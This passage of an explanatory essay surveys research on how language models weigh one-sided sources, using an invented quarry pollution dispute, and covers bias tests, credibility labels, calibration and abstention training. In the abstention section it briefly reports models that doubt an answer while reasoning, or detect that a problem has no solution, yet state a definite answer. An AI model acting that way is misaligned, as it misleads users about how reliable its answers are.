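Grok's results show how much a verdict on bias depends on the method. Dragomir and colleagues' experts gave it the highest overall score, and Grok 4 got 96% on Anthropic's mirrored test. Yet the American raters saw the models of its maker, xAI, as having the second-strongest left-leaning slant of eight companies. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), an analysis of about 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish issues, only Grok stood out from the rest. The studies used different versions of Grok, but they also measured different things, so a good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

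Generalizing from famous controversies to obscure ones is an even larger step. Tests on abortion or immigration can show whether a model avoids giving its own opinion, helps both sides and attributes contested claims. Those habits should carry over to some extent to an obscure dispute like the quarry, and a model that lacks them on famous topics will probably lack them on obscure ones too. Passing the tests is much weaker evidence that a model will handle an obscure topic well, because it may not know the facts.

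De la Fuente and colleagues warn against this inference in their own audit. Chatbots did better at refuting specific stories of past election fraud, which journalists had checked many times, than at refuting vaguer claims about ballot harvesting or voting machines. The researchers call their results an encouraging best case and say they may not extend to new, little-noticed or "hyperlocal" claims.

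### Common errors in judging

Some graders count a claim as repeated whenever it appears in an answer, even if the answer rejects it. This was part of the coding dispute between NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues. The election audit avoided the problem by coding separately whether an answer refuted a claim, took no clear position or affirmed it. A grading scheme designed for debunked claims would still need changing for the quarry, because taking no position is correct on the cause of the nitrate but fails the reader on a well-documented falsehood.

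Another error is to treat the midpoint between two sides as the truth. The Swedish study found that most models were near the middle of the country's politics. That may be a reasonable position on whether to cut taxes. On the wells, the midpoint would be that the quarry is partly to blame. No source in the record has claimed this, so a judge who rewarded the answer for moderation would be favoring a made-up claim.

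It isn't obvious what equal treatment would mean. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, measured how often search engines and chatbots mentioned political groups before the 2024 elections and compared the results with several standards, including equal shares, past votes, polls and news coverage. In the quarry example, equal shares would give each party half the attention and shares based on published pages would give the campaign 30 parts in 36, but neither standard would leave any space for the county.

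The hardest error to detect occurs when the judge is a model that learned from the same record as the model it grades. If both learned from the press release, the judge may mark "Blasting polluted the wells" as established. Adding a judge from another company helps only if that model learned from different text. In Anthropic's evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on the even-handedness of 92% of response pairs, while people in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. High agreement shows consistency, but two models that share a mistake will also agree. Some of the disagreements came from the rubric. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked.

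Before relying on a model judge, a tester can ask it what polluted the wells, with search off, to see whether its answer already favors one side. The tester then gives it the mapped record, tells it to check claims only against those pages, and has it score Answer A. A judge that misses the invented fine or the absent water test shouldn't be used to grade other answers. People should also mark a sample by hand, as de la Fuente and colleagues did with 5% of the answers that a model had coded. They estimated the model's accuracy at 92% to 100%, but those answers were about claims that fact-checkers had already covered thoroughly.

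## Weighting sources and adding missing ones

Once we know an answer is one-sided, we still have to work out how much weight the model should have given each page. A useful principle is that a statement supports a claim only to the extent that its author would have said something different if the claim were false. Suppose a campaign group blames a quarry for polluting local wells. If the group would have blamed the quarry whatever the cause, its statement is almost no evidence, even if the quarry is responsible. A county laboratory's report of nitrate in the wells is good evidence that they are polluted, because the laboratory would have reported clean water if the wells were clean.

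### Starting from even odds

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a statement supports a claim. It is the probability that the author would make the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability that the author would make it if the claim is false. A reader multiplies the odds on the claim by the ratio for each independent piece of evidence, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

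Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the quarry polluted the wells, and each party asserts its own position with probability 0.99 if it is right and 0.90 if it is wrong. These figures are illustrative, but they suit organisations that say much the same thing whatever happens. The campaign's accusation multiplies the odds of pollution by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and the company's denial divides them by 1.1.

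A reader who treats all thirty campaign pages and all six company pages as separate witnesses gets odds of

1.1<sup>30</sup> / 1.1<sup>6</sup> = 1.1<sup>24</sup> ≈ 9.85

or a probability of 91%. If the reader counts each party once, the accusation and the denial cancel out and the probability stays at 50%. Now suppose that the county's result, too much nitrate in 2 of 9 wells, is twice as likely if the quarry is to blame. That doubles the odds in both cases:

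| How the reader counts | Before the county's result | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Every page separately | 91% | 95% |
| Each party once | 50% | 67% |

The gap between the rows comes entirely from counting copies of the press release as independent evidence. The 24 editors who ran it did not each investigate the wells, and most would probably have run it whatever the condition of the wells. The county's measurement adds only four points in the top row, but it is the only evidence that changes the reader's estimate in the bottom row.

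The 67% depends on assumptions about the county's ratio and the reader's starting probability. If two contaminated wells would be just as likely with fertiliser as the cause, the county's ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 50%. With the original ratios, a reader who started at 20% would end at 33% after counting each party once, but at 83% after counting every page.

Under the same assumptions, an advocate's words are strong evidence when they go against its own interest. The company would fail to deny the charge with probability 0.01 if it were innocent and 0.10 if it were guilty, so the likelihood ratio for a missing denial is 10. Together with a single accusation from the campaign, that would give a 92% probability of guilt, slightly more than the reader got by miscounting thirty pages. The exact figure is sensitive to the assumptions (if the first probability were 0.02, the ratio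 would be 5), but an admission from either side should count for far more than another press release.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

Nobody knows these probabilities, so researchers try to estimate them. *Truth discovery* is a family of methods that rate each source by how often it agrees with the others. In a simple version, every source starts with equal weight and the program takes a vote on each question. It then scores each source by the share of questions on which that source gave the winning answer, uses the scores as weights in a new vote, and repeats this until the results stop changing.

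*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) applies source weighting to models that answer from fetched documents. The system keeps each source's documents separate, has the model write one answer per source, and combines the answers in a vote weighted by estimated reliability. This takes a lot of computation when there are many sources.

Agreement is a good sign of accuracy when sources err independently, because they are unlikely to land on the same wrong answer when many are possible. In a one-sided record, sources can agree for reasons other than accuracy. Suppose a search returns seven campaign pages, one company page and two independent pages, and all ten answer the same five questions. The three other pages agree with the campaign on three questions and share a different answer on each of the remaining two. The campaign's answers win those two by seven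 votes to three. If each page's vote is then weighted by how often it matched the winning answer, the campaign pages count at 100% and the others at 60%. The next vote on those two questions is 7 to 1.8, and the campaign's share rises from 70% to about 80%.

If the program first merges the seven campaign pages into one source, the campaign loses both disputed questions by three votes to one. That outcome may also be wrong, but at least it doesn't depend on the number of reprints. The result therefore depends heavily on what the program treats as a source, which *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* leaves to the application. A developer who treated each newspaper as a source would give the press release 24 votes.

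### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava addressed this problem in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), a paper on databases that copy from one another. Their method uses shared mistakes to detect copying, because two sources with the same unusual mistake probably have a common origin, whereas two with the same correct value may each have looked it up.

For example, suppose a newspaper gets the date of the county's test wrong one time in 20, and there are 50 plausible wrong dates, all equally likely. Two papers working independently would print the same wrong date with probability (1/20)² / 50, or 1 in 20,000. If one copied the other, the probability would be 1 in 20, or 1,000 times higher. A shared correct date is very weak evidence of copying, because its probability is about 90% for independent papers and 95% for copies.

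The program can't identify mistaken values without an estimate of the truth, and it can't estimate the truth well without discounting the copies. It therefore alternates between estimating the truth and discounting copies, using each result to improve the other.

This works best when sources list many comparable facts. A press release about one quarry may contain only a dozen, most of them correct, which leaves few shared mistakes to find. The campaign group's six posts may not share a sentence or an error with the press release, yet they come from the same organisation with the same stake. Only research into who publishes them will show this.

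### Passing credibility to the model

A developer can also tell the model how credible each page is. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, put a label of high, medium or low credibility in front of each retrieved document. Scoring relevance and source reliability from 1 to 3, they computed

credibility = min(max(relevance − age penalty, 1), source reliability)

The age penalty grows by one after each set period. Only a relevant, recent document from a reliable source gets the top label. This suits news, but with a six-month period, the longest the team used, a highly relevant county report would fall to the lowest label within a year, even though its measurement would be as good as ever.

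Untrained models made limited use of the labels, so the team trained some to use them. A retrieval program labelled documents and sentences by how well they matched a question. GPT-3.5 was then given the labelled documents and the correct answer, and wrote explanations that took the labels into account. The team trained smaller models on those explanations.

One test had 480 multiple-choice questions about the news, and random guessing would get 25% right. In its hardest version, three quarters of the documents were fake stories written by language models. The campaign's share of the quarry pages happens to be the same.

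| Model | Correct without labels | With labels | With labels and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 20.4% | 31.5% | 61.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9% | 21.3% | 44.2% |

Discarding the low-rated documents worked less well. On all seven of the team's test sets, the trained Llama model beat every model that saw only the remaining documents. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because none of those models had trained on the explanations, but discarding probably did worse because imprecise labels led to the loss of useful documents. When Pan and colleagues replaced the retrieval program's labels with perfect ones on three test sets, the Llama model's average score rose by 14.4 points.

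In the news test, real news had high source ratings and fake stories had low ones, so the ratings nearly revealed the answer. Nobody could rate the quarry pages that way without first settling the dispute.

The later paper *CrEst* (2025) estimates credibility through weak supervision, so it learns from rough signals instead of careful human labels. Simply naming the source of each passage seems to help only a little. In an experiment in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), this raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another.

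### What should a label change?

In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) argue that a source's trust label should affect how confident a model is and whether it searches further, but that its verdict should follow the content of the evidence. They gave fact-checking models the same evidence twice, swapping the "high" and "low" trust labels the second time. Confidence and requests for further search nearly always moved in the intended direction. But among the confident answers, the swap also changed 4 to 23% of verdicts in the Qwen3 models and 16 to 50% in Veri-R1, a model already trained for fact-checking.

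The likelihood calculation supports only part of their rule. When the only reason to believe a claim is its author's word, a less reliable author should move the verdict closer to "not enough information". Most of the changed verdicts involved that option, and Su and colleagues accept that a system could reasonably abstain when it has only unreliable sources. A reversal from "supported" to "refuted" is much harder to defend, because an unreliable source's support for a claim has a likelihood ratio near 1, which makes it weak evidence for the claim but not evidence against it. Yet reversals made up 13 to 40% of the changed verdicts in the main test.

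Training can encourage this mistake if the examples are lopsided. In the data that Su and colleagues used to train their own models, every claim with a low-trust source was false. A developer who used only debunked claims to train a model to distrust advocates would risk teaching it that everything advocates say is untrue. This can't be the whole explanation, since models without this training also reversed verdicts.

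Explaining the rule in the prompt made the problem worse. For one model, the share of verdicts that changed rose from 8.9% to 20.0%. Almost all of the changes involved abstention, probably because the prompt also advised against committing to a verdict on low-trust evidence alone. Training on both versions of each example, with the same correct verdict, reduced the problem in four of six tests of a model with 4 billion parameters but had no detectable effect on a model with 8 billion.

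### Ratings from outside

Many of these labels come from organisations that rate websites. Su and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, along with a hand-made list of about 150 sites and rules based on web address endings. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) used a composite of several ratings, published by Lin and colleagues in 2023. The ratings in that composite broadly agree, which is reassuring, but raters with similar methods and backgrounds could share blind spots.

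Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether 13 models give more weight to better-rated sites. They asked a question with a numerical answer, told the model that a named news site had given a different number, and measured how far the model's answer moved. The size of the move correlated only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models did no better on reliability.

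Asking a model to rate the site before reconsidering its answer raised the correlation with reliability to 0.09. The experiment suggests two reasons why it was still very low. The models' own ratings correlated only moderately with the composite (0.41), and their answers correlated only moderately with those ratings (0.46). Better knowledge of publishers would therefore solve only part of the problem. Ashkinaze and colleagues still recommend the extra instruction because it takes so little to add.

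### Labelling text during pretraining

Developers could also label each document with its source during pretraining. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. They removed the names for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters matched the average score of one trained the usual way on 50% more text.

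This does not show that the model learned which sites to trust, because the average score was the same when Gao and colleagues replaced each site's name with a random string. The labels seem to help by marking which documents belong together. The model might then learn for itself which groups are useful, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues found with artificial sources, or it might only organise the text better. Gao and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

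The labels did give users some control over the finished model. It scored 7.3 points higher on a set of common-sense questions when the address of a trivia site came before them than when the address of the forum 4chan did. In principle, a user could put the address of the county's website before a question about the wells, but nobody has tested this on a dispute. If the model had not been trained on the county's report, its answer would still be a guess.

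Follow-up studies suggest that the labels need to be specific. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained normally on 100 billion, while quality scores and broad topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that finer quality scores reduced the training needed by the same amount. However, in experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels made models worse at tasks with short prompts, which give little context.

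Gao and colleagues put the source label at the start, which may be the wrong place for attribution. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' classifier could not recover a source named there. Gao and colleagues mention earlier work by Khalifa and colleagues that added an identifier at the end so that models could name the document behind an answer. *Beyond URLs* also tried labels at the end and still needed 20% less training text. A developer who wants a model to remember that the accusation came from the campaign might therefore prefer to put the label at the end.

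### Objections to rating sources

Whoever rates sources gains influence over millions of answers. Ratings can be wrong or out of date, and commercial raters, governments and AI companies all have their own interests. One response is to avoid ratings altogether. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (Carragher, Williams and Carley, 2024) proposes changes to search rankings that need no fact-checks or labels and penalise sites only for things they control. Another response is to ask raters the easier question of who publishes a page and what that publisher has at stake. Those facts are on record and others can check them, whereas a rater's politics can influence a judgment of how reliable a site is.

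Institutions can also be captured by the people they are supposed to oversee. A county that depends on the quarry's taxes may not look hard for the cause of the nitrate. Where the state controls the press, a scale that ranks official sources highest would give propaganda the best rating, and models already tend to favour government sources. The likelihood ratio handles this better than a fixed ranking. If the county would have written "cause not identified" whether or not the quarry was responsible, that statement is not evidence either way. Its finding of excess nitrate would be stronger evidence than usual, because the county had a reason not to report it.

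A serious objection to giving advocates low weight is that they are sometimes right first. Residents may notice bad water years before an official tests it, and the campaign group may hold the only copy of a document, such as a blasting log that a worker passed on. The log should not get low weight just because the group's accusation does. It has its own likelihood ratio, which depends on how likely such a document would be to exist if the blasting had not taken place, and on whether the group could have forged it or left pages out. So a developer has good reason to weigh claims and documents separately, and not to block advocates' pages. Ashkinaze and colleagues make a related point about ratings for whole sites, since Drugs.com is a better source on drugs than on films. Similarly, the quarry company may be the best source on when it blasted but a poor one on the effects.

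The lack of ratings for small sites is the hardest problem to get around. Robertson and colleagues found no rating for most of the sites behind Google's quality warnings. In the training collection that Gao and colleagues used, the top 2% of websites supplied 65% of the text. A rater who covered only those would miss the other 98%, which have about a hundred documents or fewer each and very likely include the campaign group and the town's newspapers. A developer may be able to identify the county's site with rules based on web addresses. For the others, the developer can mark the rating as unknown or pay someone to map the record by hand, which is affordable for one quarry but not for every small dispute.

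### When nothing independent exists

Suppose the county had never tested the water and nobody else had investigated. The record would then contain only the two parties' pages. Counting each party once would give 50%, and no other weighting could justify a figure far from that, so the reader would need new evidence.

A single good test could provide it. Suppose a laboratory can correctly tell blasting residue from fertiliser 80% of the time. Its result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, which would move the probability from 50% to either 80% or 20%.

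The page reporting the test also has to reach the model. Guerra and colleagues found that a page on a new website may never reach it unless somebody submits the page to Google. It would therefore help if the county published its results as an ordinary page on its main website and used the words residents search for as well as "nitrate exceedance".

In *Data Void Exploits* (2024), Mannino, Garcia and colleagues simulated two sides competing to fill a data void. They used Wikipedia as a miniature web and chose pairs of opposing topics, such as rationalism and empiricism. They removed the pages that linked to only one topic in a pair, then let each side restore its pages one per turn. A page's rank in the search results depended on how well it matched the search terms and on its PageRank, a measure of how many pages link to it and how prominent those pages are. Each side's visibility was the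 sum of 1/rank over its pages, so a page in first place counted 1 and a page in tenth place counted 0.1.

One side could publish in random order, put its most prominent pages first, or balance prominence against cost. Putting prominent pages first gave the best result 95% of the time during the first half of the contest. It could not change the ending, because eventually both sides had published everything:

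| Contest | Pages on each side | Final visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative and procedural programming languages | 32 and 39 | 3.04 and 1.36 |
| Optimism and pessimism | 119 and 133 | 3.42 and 2.69 |
| Rationalism and empiricism | 58 and 117 | 3.04 and 2.70 |
| Classical and Keynesian economics | 240 and 90 | 1.41 and 4.97 |

In all four contests, the side with fewer pages finished ahead, presumably because its pages had better links or matched the search terms more closely. This is encouraging for a county that has one report against a campaign's thirty pages. Mannino and colleagues advise people who want to correct a record to form consortia, link to one another's pages and seek the support of prominent sites.

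However, the simulation doesn't represent which claims are true. The team assigned the roles of "disinformer" and "mitigator" arbitrarily, and the quarry company could follow the same advice. The measure also suits a page of search results better than a chatbot's answer. If the county's report ranked first and campaign pages took the next nine places, the campaign would outscore the report by 1.93 to 1, even though a model that read all ten pages would have the measurement needed to answer the question.

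Mannino and colleagues also examined a real case, the conspiracy theory about Nellie Ohr, a little-known researcher whom campaigners linked to the investigation of Donald Trump's ties to Russia. At first, sites promoting the theory filled the search results. Corrections ranked highest when major newspapers covered the story, and the results took two years to settle.

### Who would pay?

Alyukov and colleagues recommend more support for journalism and academic research. They suggest that search engines could work with reputable news organisations to fill voids in advance, and want them to pass warnings about voids on to chatbots. These proposals are sensible for topics that many people ask about. But a report on nine wells in a small town would attract few readers and little advertising, and a university might not consider it research.

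The parties have the strongest reasons to pay for tests, but the results they publish are less informative if they can hide others. Suppose the company can commission the 80% accurate test up to five times and publish only a result that identifies fertiliser as the cause. If fertiliser is the cause, the company is practically certain to get at least one such result. If the quarry is the cause, the chance is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%. The ratio in the company's favour therefore falls from 4 to about 1.5, even if the laboratory is completely honest. The company could avoid this by announcing the test in advance and committing to publish the result whatever it is, ideally with the campaign group sharing the cost and agreeing on the laboratory.

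AI companies could also help pay for missing pages, since they profit from answering such questions. Alyukov and colleagues ask them to release aggregated data on how people use chatbots, and the same data could show which pages would help the most users. A page about the quarry would rank near the bottom. The county or a state water agency is more likely to pay, because it needs to know what is in the wells whether or not anyone asks a chatbot.

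## Saying how uncertain the answer is

Until somebody pays for a better test, a model has to answer questions about the wells from existing web pages. "It is unclear whether the quarry polluted the wells" would be a true answer, but it could mean that the evidence is weak, that two parties disagree, that hardly anyone has looked, or that one side wrote most of the pages. A resident deciding whether to have a well tested would want to know which of these the model means.

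### Four kinds of uncertainty

This invented answer to the question "Did the quarry pollute the town's wells?" covers all four possibilities:

> The only available measurement, a county test, found nitrate above the limit in 2 of 9 wells. Nobody has established the cause, which could be blasting residue or farm fertiliser. A campaign group blames the quarry, and the company denies responsibility. About three quarters of the web pages on the subject come from the campaign group, mostly as reprints of one press release, so the number of pages blaming the quarry is not evidence that it is responsible.

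| What the answer expresses | Where | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about a fact | "Nobody has established the cause" | A test that can tell blasting residue from fertiliser |
| Disagreement between parties | "A campaign group blames the quarry, and the company denies responsibility" | An admission by either party |
| Thinness of the record | "the only measurement available" | More measurements, whatever they show |
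| Who wrote the record | "three quarters of the web pages" | More independent reporting |

The opening sentence has no hedge because the county measured the nitrate and nobody disputes the result. If the company disputed it without offering a conflicting test result, there would still be little reason to doubt the measurement. A second county test that also failed to identify the cause would add to the record but leave the cause just as uncertain.

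A model also has to distinguish what nobody knows from what it doesn't know itself. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that benchmarks usually classify the question, but could also classify the reason a particular model can't answer it. Nobody knows where the nitrate came from. The county knows what it measured, but a model without search may never have learned it. Such a model should say that it has no information about any tests, not that nobody has tested the water. It also can't write the last sentence of the answer above, because it has no pages to count by origin.

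### Why the usual measures fail

Researchers mostly measure a model's confidence in three ways. They can read the probabilities the model gives the tokens in its answer. If "blasting" has a probability of 0.9 after the words "The nitrate came from", the measured confidence is 90%. They can also ask the question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. Seven matching answers out of eight would give 88%. Or they can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

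Comparing a model's answers to the same question is a good way to catch invented ones, which tend to change when the question is repeated. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai and colleagues had each model answer a factual question twice and decline if the two answers differed. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%.

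The campaign's explanation would probably pass this check, because a model that has learned one side's account tends to repeat it. The word "blasting" will have a high token probability for the same reason, and there is no obvious reason for a model trained on little else about the subject to state a low percentage. All three measures show how strongly a model favors an answer. That is a fair guide to the truth when wrong answers vary and right ones don't, but a claim that one party has repeated often can produce consistent answers even if it is false.

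A well-calibrated pretrained model could make the same mistake. As Kalai and colleagues explain, pretraining tends to make a model's probabilities match its training text. Of the 36 pages that take a side on the quarry, 30 blame it. A model that matched those pages exactly would give an 83% probability that the quarry is responsible for what happened to the groundwater. That is a good estimate of how likely the next page that takes a side is to blame the quarry, but not of how likely the quarry is to be responsible.

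Giving a model web pages through search doesn't necessarily make its stated confidence more accurate. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with different kinds of evidence attached to the questions. On school maths problems without any evidence, GPT-3.5 stated 74% confidence on average but was right only 8% of the time. When it was given an explanation in which every sentence conflicted with the correct reasoning, its confidence rose to 93% and its accuracy fell to 2%. On science and trivia questions, misleading evidence lowered its confidence slightly but lowered its accuracy more. In a separate test, evidence from authoritative-looking sources raised stated confidence without always improving accuracy.

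### Neighbourhood consistency

In *Illusions of Confidence?* (January 2026), Xu, Zhao and colleagues introduced a measure of whether a model also knows the facts around an answer. They took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts and added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%, so the model's perfect consistency had not shown that it would stick to its answers.

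Their score combines the main question with *m* related ones:

score = *P*(main answer correct) × [*P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₘ]<sup>1/*m*</sup>

Each *P* is the share of repeated attempts in which the model gives the right answer. If the main question asks who held an office in a mathematical society, the related questions might cover the rest of that person's career.

Xu and colleagues wrote roughly eight related questions for each of 2,000 facts. For each of four models, they took the facts it always got right and used the related questions to score them, then compared the top 35% with the bottom 35%. Pressure from other agents reduced accuracy by 11 to 19% in the high-scoring groups and by 23 to 29% in the low-scoring ones. So the score predicts, though imperfectly, which answers will stay correct when the context is misleading.

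It is much less clear that the score could expose a one-sided claim. It requires a known right answer, and nobody has one for the cause of the nitrate. Suppose a tester provisionally counts the campaign's explanation as right, and the model gives it every time. The score then depends on the related questions. If the tester takes four from the press release, such as the number of blasting days, and the model gets each right 90% of the time, the score is 0.9. If the tester replaces two of them with questions about the county's results, which the model gets right only 10% of the time, the score is

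(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1)<sup>1/4</sup> = 0.3

The lower score does reveal that the model knows only one side's account, but the tester could have learned that from the individual answers.

A press release is a connected set of claims, so a model that has learned all of it has the kind of knowledge that gets a high score. Xu and colleagues didn't test one-sided records. They warn that relying on the score could penalise obscure knowledge, and that their training method for making facts harder to dislodge could also make false claims harder to correct. On the quarry, a high score for the campaign's account might mean that the model's answer would be hard to change by showing it the county's report.

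A more useful test would be to remove one party's pages and see how the model's answer changes. The tester gives the model all forty pages and asks how likely it is that the quarry is responsible, then removes the campaign group's pages and asks again. If the estimate falls sharply, the model's confidence depended on those pages. The tester can then do the same with the company's pages. Confidence based on the county's measurement should change little in either case. This test is only a suggestion, and researchers would need to try it on old disputes that have since been settled.

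### How sure is sure enough?

Even a model with a sound probability has to decide when to state a claim as fact. Kalai and colleagues propose putting the required confidence, *t*, in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. When *t* is 75%, the penalty is 3 points, so a claim with probability *p* has an expected score of

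*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

This is above zero only when *p* is above 75%. The probabilities in this table are illustrative:

| Claim | Probability | Expected score if stated as fact |
|---|---|---|
| The quarry polluted the wells | 2/3 | −0.33 |
| The quarry did not pollute the wells | 1/3 | −1.67 |
| Two of nine wells exceeded the limit | 98% | 0.92 |
| The campaign group blames the quarry | 99% | 0.96 |

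The two-in-three estimate comes from counting each party once. A model that asserted the accusation at that probability would lose a third of a point on average, so it should decline to name the cause and state the other two facts, much as the model answer does. But a model that counted every page separately would estimate the probability at 95%. Its expected score for stating the accusation as fact would be 0.80, so it would do so under the rule, which can't correct a probability that comes from counting reprints.

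The choice of threshold also matters. At 50%, the penalty is only 1 point, and asserting the accusation would score a third of a point on average. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* notes that the harm from an error depends on context, since a wrong capacity limit for a lift is worse than a made-up acronym. By the same reasoning, a model should be much more confident before telling a resident that the well water is safe than before saying how often the quarry blasted. The paper also acknowledges that scoring answers only as right, wrong or declined leaves out useful phrases such as "I would guess".

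Models don't follow such a rule well. In the same paper, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four would have scored higher by declining every question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested an open model, Gemma 27B, without a stated threshold. The model was as likely to answer as to decline when its confidence was about 39%, so it would usually assert a claim it was two-thirds confident in.

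Small models may hardly respond to the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. A developer who checked only how often the models declined would have mistaken this response to the wording for caution.

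### Training for calibration and abstention

Reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards good outputs, often gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. A wild guess then costs no more than admitting ignorance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence, *q*, with each answer and changed the reward to

reward = *correct* − (*q* − *correct*)²

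where *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. If a model's answers are right two times in three, stating 67% earns 0.44 on average, while stating 95% earns 0.36. The model does best by finding the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being right.

The team trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that each came with eight paragraphs of text. In two thirds of the examples, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, which resembles a search that misses the county's report. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. It was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy was nearly the same. On six other sets of questions, it was 0.46 and 0.21 respectively. This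 is a large improvement, but a gap of 21 percentage points on unfamiliar material is still too wide for a reader to take the model's stated confidence literally.

Developers can also reward a model for declining. The obvious method is to give full reward for success, part of it for declining and none for an error. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that this can go badly wrong. They trained a small program to solve a maze or retreat to a safe square, and with a reward of 0.4 for retreating it soon retreated every time. Once a system almost always declines, it produces too few successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues therefore maximised

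(1 − *c*) × log *P*(success) + *c* × log[1 − *P*(error)]

where a higher *c* makes the model more cautious. The first logarithm falls steeply as the chance of success approaches zero, which keeps pushing the model to attempt problems. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and cost only 3.1 percentage points of success. The model could solve only about a fifth of the problems to begin with, so it had mostly replaced failed attempts with "I don't know".

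Both methods address models' tendency to answer questions they should not answer outright, which *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) had measured in 20 models. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 such questions, drawn from 20 datasets. Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones, and extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24%. Some models expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models could internally detect that a problem had no solution without saying so.

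These models are now old, but the pattern in their results is useful. They did best on questions nobody knows the answer to, and struggled with missing context and false premises. This suggests a model may be better at saying that the cause of the nitrate is unknown than at handling "Why did the state fine the quarry?", which assumes a fine that never happened.

Later work has produced harder tests and more targeted training. *EARS* (2026) describes an example of each. RefusalBench makes controlled changes to answerable questions so that the information becomes uncertain, and Abstain-R1 trains models to decline and ask for clarification. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour on concepts that don't exist reliably predicts its behaviour on rare real ones. This supports asking about an invented quarry as a check when testing a model without search.

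All this training depends on somebody knowing the right answer, or at least knowing that the model should decline. Nobody knows what caused the nitrate, so nobody can reward a model for being right about it. If the developer took the answer key from the web, the campaign's explanation could become the "correct" answer, and training would make the model more confident in it.

A developer could instead label such questions "I don't know". *K2-Horizon* (2026) does this for questions that depend on a particular source or date, such as the calories in a product. That is sensible for a model without search, but a model that kept the habit when searching might withhold the county's result along with the cause. Rewarding each part of an answer separately, using mapped disputes, would be better. The model would earn credit for stating the measurement, attributing the accusation and leaving the cause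 open, all of which can be graded without knowing what polluted the wells.

Good calibration on familiar facts may not carry over to obscure ones, whatever the method. Moon corrected the models' confidence using TriviaQA questions, then applied the correction to PopQA, which deliberately includes little-known subjects. At the 75% threshold, the correction did worse than offering the models "I abstain" as a reply.

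### What readers do with uncertainty

An accurate warning is useful only if it changes what people believe or do. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer that was wrong half the time. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of its argument, or shading on individual uncertain words.

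Shading made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays barely changed agreement but made people less confident in their own answers, and the scores for each step also made them less likely to look anything up. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, though the questions may have been too hard, and with about 48 people in each group the study could have missed a small benefit. Still, showing uncertainty in more detail didn't make people more careful.

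Other experiments had similar results. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes one in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept an answer, but no more accurate, presumably because they became warier of right answers too. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low, so they responded to the difference, but only slightly.

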